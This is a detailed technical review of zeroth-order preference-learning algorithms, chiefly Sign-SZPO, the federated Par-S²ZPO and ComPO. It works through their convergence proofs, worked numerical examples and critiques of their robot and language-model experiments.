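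Zhang and Ying's second algorithm uses only that shared conclusion. They called it ZSPO in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (2025) and renamed it for the published version, *Sign-SZPO* (2026). The algorithm draws a Gaussian perturbation $v$, collects $N$ comparisons between the current and the perturbed policy, and takes a fixed-size step along $v$ if the perturbed policy wins most of them, or along $-v$ if it loses. It needs no link function and assumes only that people are more likely to choose the better attempt, and that this likelihood grows with the difference between the two attempts.

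The sign is enough because, for a small $\mu$,

$$V(\theta+\mu v)-V(\theta)\approx\mu\,\langle\nabla V(\theta),v\rangle.$$

The sign of the left side therefore shows whether $v$ points uphill or downhill. If the verdicts are right, every step goes uphill, and the average progress per step is 0.80 times the gradient's length, the same factor as in FeedSign's theorem.

Zhang and Ying compared the two algorithms on two simulated robots, one that runs (HalfCheetah) and one that hops (Hopper). ZPG always assumed a logistic link function, while the 101 simulated judges followed either a logistic or a linear one. The table shows scores after 1,000 updates, averaged over 50 random seeds.

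| Robot and true link function | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah, linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper, linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

When ZPG's assumption was correct, Sign-SZPO, which discards the size of the difference, scored 8% lower than ZPG on one robot and less than 1% lower on the other, with overlapping confidence intervals on both. When the assumption was wrong, Sign-SZPO scored 15% and 6% higher. Part of ZPG's drop may instead have occurred because the linear judges were less sensitive to small differences, but Sign-SZPO's scores fell little with the same judges. Zhang and Ying explain that a wrong link function leaves ZPG's direction correct but makes its step size erratic.

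### One round of Par-S²ZPO

Par-S²ZPO divides this procedure among $K$ devices. Before training, the server splits the $d$ weights into $K$ blocks of equal size and assigns one block to each device. The blocks could be the layers of a neural network. Each device also has access to a panel of $P$ people. A round then runs as follows:

1. The server draws a perturbation $v$ in which every entry is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and sends it to all devices.
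2. Device $k$ changes only its own block. Its perturbed policy has weights $\theta+\mu v_k$, where $v_k$ equals $v$ inside the block and is zero elsewhere.
3. The device runs the current and the perturbed policy to produce $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ attempts in each batch.
4. The panel compares the two batches in each pair and decides by majority. The majority of these $N$ decisions is the verdict $O_k$, which is $+1$ if the perturbed policy won and $-1$ if it lost.
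5. The device sends $O_k$ to the server and the other devices.
6. The server and all devices make the same update, with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}O_k\,v_k.$$

For example, suppose a policy has four weights, $(1.0,\,2.0,\,-1.0,\,0.5)$. Device 1 has the first two and device 2 has the other two. Let the unknown true gradient be $(0.3,\,0.1,\,0.4,\,-0.2)$, with $\mu=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$. The server draws $v=(+1,-1,-1,+1)$.

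| | Device 1 | Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed policy | (1.1, 1.9, −1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 2.0, −1.1, 0.6) |
| Slope along its perturbation | 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 | −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 |
| Verdict, if the panel is right | +1 | −1 |
| Change to its block | (+0.05, −0.05) | (+0.05, −0.05) |

The new weights are $(1.05,\,1.95,\,-0.95,\,0.45)$. The second weight moved the wrong way because device 1 tested it together with a more important weight. The value still rises by about $0.05\times(0.2+0.6)=0.04$. A single verdict on the whole perturbation would have been negative, since the slopes add up to −0.4. The resulting step would have raised the value by only 0.02.

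With one device, Par-S²ZPO is Sign-SZPO with a different kind of perturbation. If there were one device per weight and every verdict were correct, it would find the sign of every gradient entry, as signSGD does. For numbers of devices between these two, the $K$ verdicts determine which of $2^K$ possible updates is applied, so five devices allow 32 possible updates.

### Stacking instead of voting

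In Par-S²ZPO, voting takes place only within each device's panel. The server concatenates the panels' results, so no device can overrule another's result. By contrast, all devices vote on every weight in signSGD with majority vote, and on the same direction in FeedSign.

A faulty or malicious device therefore controls its block. With 31 devices, it decides the direction of 3.2% of the weights in every round, whereas it would seldom change the result if the devices voted. If it always reverses its verdict, it keeps moving those weights in a harmful direction, and the other devices can only adapt their own blocks in response. Wang and colleagues' robot experiments include a check by a panel on the server, but neither the algorithm nor the theorem includes this check. A phone that goes offline causes a milder problem, because its block stops improving until it returns.

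Honest users who disagree can also end up with a model that is worse for everyone. Suppose the policy has two weights, $a$ and $b$. The users of device 1 want both weights to be 1, those of device 2 want both to be −1, and each group's loss is half the squared distance from its ideal. Device 1 controls $a$ and moves it to 1, while device 2 controls $b$ and moves it to −1. Each group then has a loss of 2, whereas each would have a loss of 1 at $(0,0)$, where gradient descent on the average loss would end.

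Wang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that all panelists have the same hidden scores and the same link function, so any panel could replace any other. The assumption is reasonable when the task is to make a robot run fast, but not when thousands of phone owners judge the style of an answer.

### What a panel can distinguish

Even identical, attentive judges can systematically prefer the worse policy. In Zhang and Ying's example, policy A always scores 1. Policy B scores 2 with probability $q$. Otherwise, it scores 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, which averages 1. B is the better policy because its average score is $1+q$. But judges who always choose the higher-scoring attempt prefer B's with probability $0.2+0.8q$, which is below one half when $q$ is less than 0.375. At $q=0.2$, they choose A's 64% of the time.

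More comparisons of this kind would only make the wrong verdict more certain. Larger batches help because they bring the average scores closer to the true values. If the judges compare averages over four attempts at $q=0.2$, B wins 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

Using more judges per pair can even make the comparison of policies less accurate. At $q=0.3$, a single judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers B 50.7% of the time, because the judge is nearly certain to notice when B leads by 4 but often misses when B trails by 1. A very large panel of such judges would notice both and choose B only 44% of the time. Wang and colleagues state that a larger panel makes the preference more accurate, which is true for a given pair of batches but not always for the policies that produced them.

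Distinguishability measures this limit. Let $\sigma_P$ be the panel's link function, which gives the probability that most of the $P$ panelists prefer a batch with a given lead in average score, and let $\varsigma_P(x)=\sigma_P(x)-\frac12$ be the panel's advantage over a coin toss. The distinguishability $\epsilon^*_D$ is the smallest gap such that, whenever the values of two policies differ by more than this,

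$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varsigma_P(\bar r_1-\bar r_2)\big]\ \ge\ \frac12\,\varsigma_P\Big(\frac{V_1-V_2}{2}\Big).$$

Here $V_1$ is the higher value, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the average scores of random batches of $D$ attempts. The left side is the panel's actual advantage over a coin toss. The condition requires it to be at least half of the advantage the panel would have if the batches always differed by exactly half the true gap. (The paper defines $\epsilon^*_D$ as the largest such gap, but no largest one exists, because gaps above $H$ meet the condition trivially.)

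With a linear link function, $\epsilon^*_D$ is zero, because the average advantage then depends only on the average scores. In general, Zhang and Ying prove that $\epsilon^*_D$ shrinks at least as fast as $H/\sqrt D$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes batches four times as large, but people can compare only a limited number of attempts at once. The constant in the proof is also so large that, for batches of fewer than 45 attempts, the proven bound exceeds $H$, the largest gap possible.

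ZPG has no such limit because it recovers the score differences themselves and averages them. The extra error comes from not knowing the link function.

### The convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues measure progress with the block-sum norm, which is the length of the gradient within each block, added up over the blocks:

$$\|g\|_{\mathcal P}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|g_k\|.$$

In the example with four weights, the gradient has length 0.316 in the first block and 0.447 in the second, so its block-sum norm is 0.763. Its ordinary length is 0.548. The block-sum norm is between 1 and $\sqrt K$ times the ordinary length. It reaches the upper limit when the gradient has the same length in every block, and the lower limit when the gradient is zero in all blocks but one. With one weight per block, it is the sum of absolute values that appears in signSGD's theorem.

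The theorem assumes that $V$ is $L$-smooth, which means that $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The step size falls over time in proportion to $\sqrt{H/(dt)}$, and $\mu$ stays fixed. For weights $\theta_R$ from a randomly chosen round, with earlier rounds somewhat more likely,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla V(\theta_R)\|_{\mathcal P}=\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{Hd}{T}}+\mu d+\frac{K\epsilon^*_D}{\mu}+\frac K\mu\,\varsigma_P^{-1}\big(\sqrt{4/N}\big)\Big).$$

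The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants, including $L$, and logarithmic factors. More rounds shrink only the first term. The second term grows with the perturbation distance $\mu$, because the slope measured over a long distance can differ from the slope at the current weights. The last two terms come from the limits of distinguishability and from wrong majority verdicts. Both grow as $\mu$ shrinks, because policies closer together are harder to tell apart.

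With the best compromise for $\mu$, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt d\;\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\sqrt{K\epsilon^*_D}+\sqrt{K\varsigma_P^{-1}\big(\sqrt{4/N}\big)}\Big).$$

This choice of $\mu$ depends on $\epsilon^*_D$ and the link function, both unknown, so in practice a developer has to find $\mu$ by trial.

### How the proof works

The first step uses smoothness. Every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, so the squared length of the step is $\eta^2d$. Writing $g$ for the gradient at $\theta_t$, smoothness gives

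$$V(\theta_{t+1})-V(\theta_t)\ \ge\ \eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}O_k\langle g,v_k\rangle-\frac L2\eta^2d.$$

The sum is the progress along the gradient, and the last term is the most that curvature can take away.

Next, Wang and colleagues show that a random sign vector is usually well enough aligned with the gradient. If the verdict is right, device $k$ contributes $|\langle g,v_k\rangle|$. For the first block in the example, with gradient $(0.3,\,0.1)$, the four possible sign vectors give slopes of ±0.4 and ±0.2. The average absolute slope is 0.3, close to the gradient's length of 0.316. For blocks of any size, they prove that the average is at least $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, of the gradient's length, by comparing the second and fourth moments of the slope to show that it cannot be near zero most of the time. Curvature can still reverse the sign of the value difference when the slope is shallow, which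 adds an error of at most $\mu Ld/K$ per block.

The third step limits the damage from wrong verdicts. A wrong verdict turns a gain of $|w|$ into a loss of $|w|$, where $w=\langle g,v_k\rangle$ is the slope, so it costs $2|w|$. The proof divides slopes into three ranges:

- **Below $\mu Ld/K+\epsilon^*_D/\mu$**, the panel may be unable to tell the policies apart. The proof assumes that the verdict is always wrong, which costs little because the slope is shallow.
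- **Above that level**, each of the $N$ decisions is more likely to be right than wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, then limits the error rate of the majority to $\exp\big(-\frac N2\varsigma_P^2(\mu|w|/4)\big)$. If the slope is also at least $\frac4\mu\varsigma_P^{-1}(\sqrt{4/N})$, this error rate is at most $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%.
- **Between the two levels**, the cost is at most $\frac8\mu\varsigma_P^{-1}(\sqrt{4/N})$, again because the slope is not very steep.

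An error rate of 13.5% subtracts up to 0.27 of the block's gradient length from the 0.58, leaving at least 0.31, which the paper rounds down to a quarter.

Finally, the proof sums over blocks and rounds. Summing over blocks turns the individual gradient lengths into the block-sum norm and gives the last two terms of the theorem their factor $K$, since each device's panel can err. Over all rounds, $V$ can rise by at most $H$. If the gradient stayed large, the guaranteed gains would eventually exceed $H$, so the average gradient must be small, apart from the error terms. The step sizes add up to about $\sqrt{HT/d}$, and dividing $H$ by this sum gives the first term, $\sqrt{Hd/T}$.

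### Why the number of devices cancels out

Wang and colleagues' most interesting claim is that $K$ devices need no more attempts in total than one device does. They assume that each block has about the same share of the gradient, so that the block-sum norm is $\sqrt K$ times the ordinary length. Dividing the bound by $\sqrt K$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla V(\theta_R)\|=\sqrt d\;\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{\frac H{TK}}+\sqrt{\epsilon^*_D}+\sqrt{\varsigma_P^{-1}\big(\sqrt{4/N}\big)}\Big).$$

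Each device produces $2ND$ attempts per round, so the total is $A=2NDKT$. Replacing $TK$ with $A/(2ND)$ turns the first term into $\sqrt{2NDH/A}$, which does not contain $K$. With 16 pairs of single attempts per round, ten devices produce 32,000 attempts in 100 rounds. One device produces the same number in 1,000 rounds and gets the same guarantee, so adding devices saves time but does not reduce human effort.

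The example with four weights shows where the speed-up comes from. Averaged over all possible perturbations, two correct verdicts, each on half the weights, give a total slope of 0.70, while one correct verdict on all four gives 0.45. The ratio is 1.56, close to the $\sqrt2$ the theory predicts for large, evenly divided models. A steeper slope also allows a longer step, so with the best step size, progress per round grows in proportion to $K$.

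Changing one block affects the model's behaviour less than changing all the weights, so the policies are harder for the panels to tell apart. To keep the difference equally visible, $\mu$ must grow in proportion to $\sqrt K$. With 100 devices, each weight in a block has to move ten times as far as with one device.

The result also requires every device to have its own full panel of judges. Zhang and Ying tested smaller panels using ZBCPG, a version of ZPG that perturbs a random subset of the weights by plus or minus a fixed amount. When they divided a fixed pool of simulated judges among more parallel devices, training converged faster but ended with a worse policy.

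### Gaps between the theorem and the algorithm

The equal shares in this derivation depend on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the server draws new random blocks in every round, but in Par-S²ZPO the server creates them once, before training. If the blocks are layers and one layer has nearly all of the gradient, the block-sum norm is close to the ordinary length. The bound then gives no speed-up from extra devices, and its error floor is $\sqrt K$ times higher.

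Random blocks make this unlikely if many weights matter. *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2021) proves that random blocks contain nearly equal numbers of non-zero gradient entries with high probability. For ten blocks and 100,000 non-zero entries, the chance that any block exceeds its equal share by more than 10% is below one in a trillion. With 10,000 entries, the formula guarantees only that the chance is below 71%. The result ignores the size of the entries and applies to a single point in training. Drawing new blocks in every round would remove most of the difficulty. The devices could derive the blocks from a shared seed, and the inequality for a single round would hold unchanged. Groups of users who disagree would also take turns controlling each block, instead of each group permanently controlling one.

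A second gap is that the bound does not cover small numbers of comparisons, $N$. The expression $\varsigma_P^{-1}(\sqrt{4/N})$ is the lead in score at which the panel's advantage over a coin toss equals $\sqrt{4/N}$. That advantage cannot exceed one half, so the expression is undefined unless $N$ is at least 16. With a logistic link function, the advantage never quite reaches one half, so $N$ must be at least 17. Different constants in the same proof could lower the minimum to about 6, which is still above the $N = 1$ used in the robot experiments.

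The error floor is the most serious weakness. More rounds cannot reduce it, and both of its terms shrink slowly. One term depends on the square root of $\epsilon^*_D$, whose proven bound falls as $1/\sqrt D$, so halving this term takes batches 16 times as large. Halving the term due to wrong verdicts takes roughly 16 times as many pairs.

The floor also grows with $\sqrt d$, which makes it too high to be informative for large models. Because $V$ is smooth and lies between 0 and $H$, the length of its gradient is at most $\sqrt{2LH}$, even for an untrained policy. With the constant $L$ restored, the distinguishability part of the floor is about $\sqrt{Ld\epsilon^*_D}$, which is lower than $\sqrt{2LH}$ only if $\epsilon^*_D$ is below roughly $H/d$. For the robot policies in the Sign-SZPO tests, which have about 6,000 weights, the proven rate $H/\sqrt D$ would guarantee this only for batches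 of at least about 36 million attempts.

Similarly, the first term falls below the automatic limit only when $TK$ exceeds a multiple of $d$. An adapter with 40 million weights and 16 comparisons per device per round would need at least 640 million comparisons, which would take a thousand users 350 years at five comparisons a day each.

These figures describe the worst case. Sign-SZPO learned with one pair of attempts per update, and the low effective rank that explains FeedSign's success with large models could also help here. Wang and colleagues do not include effective rank in their analysis, so the theorem gives no assurance for language models. It also guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a nearly flat point, which may not be the best policy.

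### Communication and memory

Wang and colleagues count $d+K$ bits of communication per update, $d$ for the perturbation and $K$ for one verdict from each device. The perturbation is the same size as a signSGD upload, 875 MB for all 7 billion weights of the example model or 5 MB for the adapter, but the server sends it to the devices, and each device uploads only one bit. This count holds only if one broadcast reaches every device. Over separate internet connections, the server would send 875 GB per round to reach 1,000 phones with the full-model perturbation.

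Nearly all of this traffic is unnecessary, because the devices can generate the random perturbation from a shared seed, as in FeedSign. With 1,000 devices, each would then download the seed and 125 bytes of verdicts per round, regardless of model size. A phone that missed 1,000 rounds could catch up by downloading about 125 KB. In FeedSign it would need only 125 bytes, because there is one verdict per round instead of one per device.

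The partition also saves memory, because a device stores only the current policy and the perturbed values of its own block, which add $d/K$ weights. With five devices, each stores 1.2 copies of the model instead of two, which is the 40% saving that Wang and colleagues report. A device that perturbs the weights in place and then restores them from the seed, as MeZO does, needs no second copy, with or without a partition.

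Human effort is much harder to reduce than communication or memory use. With $N=16$, the smallest value the theorem allows, and single attempts instead of batches, a phone owner would have to compare 16 pairs of answers before the phone could send its one bit. At five judgments a day, one round would take more than three days.

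## Par-S²ZPO on simulated robots

Wang and colleagues tested Par-S²ZPO on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the running Half Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper, Swimmer, and the two-legged Walker2D. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the robot's body parts and sets the forces at its joints. The simulator scores every attempt, but Par-S²ZPO receives information about the scores only through the choices of simulated judges.

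Each policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. According to the *Walker2D* documentation from Gymnasium, a standard library of simulated tasks, Walker2D has 17 inputs and 6 outputs, so its network has about 5,700 weights. The 40-million-parameter adapter is about 7,000 times as large. The tests therefore do not show whether a verdict would still be informative if each device changed millions of weights at once, as it might with a language model.

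Before fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues trained every policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients and numerical rewards. Starting from a trained policy resembles fine-tuning a pretrained language model, but the initial training here relies on the kind of reward that human judgments are supposed to replace. Most of the final performance may come from this stage. The results table omits the scores before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much the judges' feedback added.

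### What the simulated judges can see

Each device had a panel of 100 judges, who all compared the same single pair of batches in each round ($N=1$). If one batch led by $x$ points in average score, a judge preferred it with probability $0.5+0.01x$, capped at 1. With a 10-point lead, each judge is right 60% of the time and the majority 97%, and with a 50-point lead every judge is right.

People would struggle to match this. Under Gymnasium's default settings, the Walker2D robot earns 1 point per step it stays upright and 125 points per metre it moves forward, minus a tiny penalty for effort. An attempt lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds. A 10-point lead equals 8 cm in a walk of about 11 metres.

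A large panel corrects the judges' mistakes but not the random variation between attempts, because every judge sees the same pair of batches. Suppose the perturbed policy scores 50 points higher on average, and single attempts have a standard deviation of 200. The panel nearly always picks the batch with the higher score, but with one attempt per batch, that batch comes from the better policy only 57% of the time. With four attempts per batch, this rises to 64%.

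Wang and colleagues chose the batch size $D$ by plotting average scores before and after a perturbation, using 500 batches per policy (150 for Hopper). For Hopper and Swimmer, single attempts already separated the two policies well. For Half Cheetah and Walker2D, the distributions overlapped heavily with single attempts and much less with four, so the later experiments used $D=4$ for these two robots and $D=1$ for the others. The theorem predicts a trade-off, since larger batches leave fewer attempts for additional rounds. The plots show that larger batches make policies easier to distinguish, but not which batch size produces the best final policy.

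The judges would be more useful if each compared a different pair of single attempts. In the example above, 100 judges would then reach the right majority 90% of the time instead of 57%. This would require more simulated attempts but no extra human judgments. It would also raise $N$ to 100, which the theorem covers, unlike $N=1$.

### One device or fifteen

With one device, training ran for 150 rounds, or 30 on Hopper. With more devices, Wang and colleagues divided the number of rounds by the number of devices, so that the device panels always made the same total number of comparisons. Fifteen devices therefore trained for ten rounds, or two on Hopper. The table shows average scores over 20 runs.

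| Robot | 1 device, Gaussian | 1 device, binary | 5 devices, binary | 10 devices, binary | 15 devices, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,375 ± 31 | 4,395 ± 28 | 4,399 ± 32 | 4,422 ± 25 | 4,425 ± 29 |
| Hopper | 2,558 ± 119 | 2,625 ± 79 | 2,658 ± 76 | 2,595 ± 103 | 2,583 ± 85 |
| Swimmer | 94.9 ± 4.5 | 91.4 ± 1.7 | 94.6 ± 2.0 | 92.6 ± 1.3 | 91.8 ± 1.4 |
| Walker2D | 2,376 ± 58 | 2,434 ± 55 | 2,649 ± 42 | 2,553 ± 60 | 2,651 ± 51 |

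Binary perturbations, in which every entry is plus or minus 1, did about as well as Gaussian ones. The scores differed by less than 4% on every robot, and binary perturbations did better on three of the four.

Wang and colleagues conclude that, given the standard deviations, performance is the same for every number of devices. On Walker2D, however, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between five devices and one. Five devices scored 215 points (9%) higher, equivalent to 1.7 metres of extra distance in the same 8 seconds. A standard deviation describes the spread of single runs, and the average of 20 runs is about 4.5 times more precise. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as the paper calls them, the gap is 14 times its standard error. If they are standard errors, which the paper uses in another comparison, the gap is still 3.1 times its standard error.

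The gain is consistent with the theorem, which sets only an upper limit on the remaining gradient. But ten devices scored lower than five, so the results don't show a steady benefit from adding devices.

One possible cause is a check that the theorem leaves out. After each round, another panel of 100 judges, on the server, compared the updated policy with the current one, and training kept the update only if this panel preferred it. Three rejections in a row halved both the step size (initially 0.01) and the perturbation distance (initially 0.05). If these comparisons are decided mostly by chance, this would happen about once every 14 rounds, which means about ten halvings in 150 rounds, two in 30 rounds and fewer than one in ten rounds. A run with one device could then end with steps a thousand times smaller than at the start, and many of its rounds would barely improve the policy. Smaller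 steps also make the two policies harder to tell apart, which leads to more chance rejections. Wang and colleagues report no runs without the check, so its effect is unknown.

The experiments also used the Adam optimizer, whereas the theorem assumes plain steps that shrink on a fixed schedule. According to the paper, the experiments applied Adam after the server panel had accepted an update. Because Adam averages recent updates, training may have continued with a different policy from the one the panel had approved.

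Policies can also score about the same when none has improved much. All the Swimmer policies scored between 91 and 95, but the documentation of EnvPool, another library of simulated tasks, lists a reward threshold of 360, the usual mark of a solved task. On Hopper with 15 devices, two updates at the initial step size could change each weight by at most about 0.02. The similar scores on these robots may therefore be due more to the shared pretraining than to equally efficient learning.

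### The comparison with FedAvg-S²ZPO

The abstract says that Par-S²ZPO outperforms "a FedAvg-based RLHF", but this baseline, FedAvg-S²ZPO, is also a sign-based zeroth-order method. In it, each of five devices perturbs the whole policy, uses its panel to choose between the two directions, and contributes the chosen direction to an average. Par-S²ZPO scored higher on all four robots over 20 runs. The experiments support dividing the weights among devices, but they did not compare Par-S²ZPO with gradient-based methods such as FedRLHF or federated DPO.

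Wang and colleagues attribute Par-S²ZPO's advantage to having more updates to choose from, because its five verdicts select one of 32 possible updates. But FedAvg-S²ZPO also combines five verdicts, each on a different perturbation, which gives 32 possible averages.

A difference in scale is a more likely cause. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over the five blocks. With correct verdicts, the value rises per unit of step size by about 0.80 in FedAvg-S²ZPO and by $\sqrt5\times0.80=1.78$ in Par-S²ZPO. But FedAvg-S²ZPO's step is also $\sqrt5$ times shorter, because it averages five independent perturbations, so both methods gain the same amount for the same distance moved. FedAvg-S²ZPO might have kept up with a larger step size.

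The perturbation distance matters too. Changing every weight by 0.05 moves a test policy $\sqrt5$ times further from the current policy than changing a fifth of the weights by the same amount. A verdict on a more distant policy is a less reliable guide to the local slope. The paper gives one set of initial values for all experiments. If both methods used it, Adam may have made their step lengths similar, but not their perturbation distances. A fair test would tune both the step length and the perturbation distance for each method.

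With five devices, Par-S²ZPO needs 40% less memory than this baseline, which stores two full policies on each device. For Walker2D at 32 bits per weight, that means 27 KB instead of 46 KB. Wang and colleagues calculated the percentage from the number of stored weights and did not measure memory, battery use or connection time on a phone or robot. At this size, any phone could store thousands of copies of either version.

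### The number of human judgments

If the judges were people, a run with $K$ devices and $T$ rounds would take $100(K+1)T$ judgments, including the server panel's. The table applies this formula to Walker2D. Each judgment covers two batches of four attempts, so watching all eight attempts one after another takes up to 64 seconds.

| Devices | Rounds | People on all panels | Judgments per person | Total judgments | Total viewing time |
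|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 30,000 | 533 hours |
| 5 | 30 | 600 | 30 | 18,000 | 320 hours |
| 10 | 15 | 1,100 | 15 | 16,500 | 293 hours |
| 15 | 10 | 1,600 | 10 | 16,000 | 284 hours |

Half Cheetah and Swimmer use the same number of judgments, and Hopper uses a fifth as many. The device panels make 15,000 of the judgments in every row. The server panel adds another 15,000 with one device but only 1,000 with fifteen, so the single-device runs used nearly twice as much feedback as the largest federation. The server panel also fits poorly with the purpose of federated training, because it requires human feedback from outside the devices.

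Comparing short clips would save time. In *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning from people with conflicting goals, two of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of 50-step clips of a simulated cheetah in under 30 minutes, or less than 9 seconds per judgment. At that pace, 18,000 judgments would take at most 45 hours. But a 50-step clip covers a twentieth of a full attempt, so it can miss a later fall.

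Methods that train a reward model can use each judgment many times, while Par-S²ZPO uses it for one update and then discards it. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles et al., 2025) trained a simulated walker from 1,000 simulated comparisons and reached a score of 815, compared with 931 for PPO with the true reward. These results are not directly comparable with those of Par-S²ZPO, because the simulated walkers and starting policies differ. Still, a device with enough memory for a reward model might need far less of its owner's time.

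### Replacing the simulated judges with people

Real people might not judge by the simulator's score. For acrobatic drone flight, Merk and colleagues found that hand-written rewards agreed with human judgments only 60.7% of the time. Walking is easier to score, but the choice of judge can still matter. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies trained on human labels with policies trained on labels computed from the reward. The policies trained on human labels scored lower on two sets of Walker2D recordings (90.8 versus 108.1 and 59.4 versus 66.3) but slightly higher on Hopper (109.3 versus 105.7). A lower score does not prove that people would like the result less, since the score may omit something they care about.

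People also differ from one another, whereas Par-S²ZPO's simulated judges all share the same hidden scores. *PrefMoE* (2026) used robot comparisons from 100 crowd workers to train a reward model that can represent several sets of criteria. Representing several sets helped most when the recorded behaviour varied in quality. When nearly all of it was good, the workers' criteria appeared to converge. In *LEMUR*, one participant was told to favour speed and the other calm movement. Training on the first person's choices produced long, bounding strides, and the second's produced a low crouch that covered less ground.

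A Par-S²ZPO panel would hide such a split. A vote of 60 to 40 among identical judges suggests that one batch leads by about 10 points, but among real people it could mean that 60 want a fast robot and 40 want a calm one. The device would send the same bit in both cases.

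## ComPO and CA-ZODPO, which align language models without backpropagation

Par-S²ZPO has trained only small robot policies, and FeedSign has trained language models only on tasks with correct answers. Neither result shows that updates from random perturbations can align a language model with preferences. Only centralized studies, with all the data in one place, have tested this so far.

*Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (Galatolo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes ZOPrO, an early method for aligning language models without backpropagation. ZOPrO perturbs the policy, scores freshly generated answers with a reward model and moves the policy in the direction that scores better. One round of training Llama 3.2 1B as a conversational assistant raised the average reward by 0.25 in 80 minutes, with peak memory of 12 GB.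 RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients, raised it by 0.5 in five hours, with peak memory of 18.5 GB. The study measured progress only by the reward model's scores, and badly chosen step sizes sometimes made the policy degenerate. ComPO and CA-ZODPO need no reward model because they work directly on stored preference pairs.

### ComPO's one-bit test

ComPO appeared in *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and, with further experiments, in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It changes only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. In Mistral 7B, this layer has 131 million weights. One step uses one preference pair:

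1. Draw 1,600 random directions $z_i$ of length 1.
2. Move the output layer a distance of 0.0005 along each direction, and compute the probabilities of the two stored answers.
3. Set $y_i=-1$ if the preferred answer has become likelier and the rejected one less likely. Otherwise set $y_i=+1$.
4. Add up all the $y_iz_i$, scale the sum to length 1 and set its small entries to zero. Call the result $\hat g$.
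5. Let $p$ be the share of directions that passed the test. If $p$ exceeds 20%, change the output weights by $-\gamma p\,\hat g$, where $\gamma$ sets the step size. Otherwise skip the pair.

The two-part test addresses a weakness of DPO called likelihood displacement. DPO rewards a larger gap between the two answers, so it can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" and becomes much more likely to answer "Yes".

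A two-weight example shows how the test avoids this. Let $a=(1,0)$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and $b=(2,1)$ that of the rejected answer. DPO moves along $a-b=(-1,-1)$, which lowers both. For small perturbations, the directions that pass ComPO's test lie between $a$ and $-b$, and their average points along

$$\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}=(0.11,\,-0.45).$$

A step this way raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one.

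However, only 7% of random directions pass the test in this example, which is below the 20% threshold, so ComPO would skip the pair. The pass rate is the angle between $a$ and $b$ divided by 360°, so a pair needs an angle of at least 72° to meet the threshold. Pairs whose gradients point in similar directions are the most prone to displacement, but ComPO skips many of them. For the first ten pairs in one experiment, average pass rates ranged from 15% to 37%, and three pairs fell below the threshold.

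### A theorem with an impossible assumption

The convergence theorem for ComPO assumes a smooth function $f$ that decreases exactly when a change passes the test. Three versions of a model show that no such function can exist in general. Suppose that, compared with model A, model B's log-probabilities are 2 higher for the preferred answer and 0.5 higher for the rejected one, while model C's are 1 higher for the preferred answer and 1 lower for the rejected one.

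Going from A to B fails the test because both answers become more likely, and going back fails because both become less likely. The assumption therefore requires $f$ to be equal at A and B, and by the same reasoning at B and C. But going from A to C passes the test, so $f$ must be lower at C than at A, which is a contradiction. Testing only whether the gap between the answers had grown would avoid the problem but bring back likelihood displacement.

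The theorem also assumes that few weights matter, which would allow a modest number of tests to find a good direction. With 1,600 tests and 131 million weights, the estimated direction is otherwise almost perpendicular to the true one. Step 4 is meant to keep the important entries, but the measured numbers look like noise. At the threshold used for Mistral, a completely random vector would keep 1.18% of its entries, the same share that Chen and colleagues report. (At other thresholds, the match is looser.)

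Without clipping, ComPO slightly lowered the win rate of the model it started from. Keeping 1% to 6% of the entries raised the win rate by about two points, and keeping only 0.15% left it almost unchanged. Clipping also makes the step about three times shorter, which may be why it helped. The study didn't test a smaller step without clipping, which might have worked equally well.

### What ComPO adds after DPO

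The experiments used UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs labelled by AI. Chen and colleagues set aside the low-margin pairs, in which neither answer is more than about 20 times as likely as the other under the starting model. They call these pairs noisy but do not assume that their labels are wrong. They trained each model with DPO on the remaining pairs, then with ComPO on the first 100 low-margin pairs.

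The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The scores include a correction for answer length.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, all pairs | DPO, no low-margin pairs | The same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 7.3% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 16.5% | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 3.2% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
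| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

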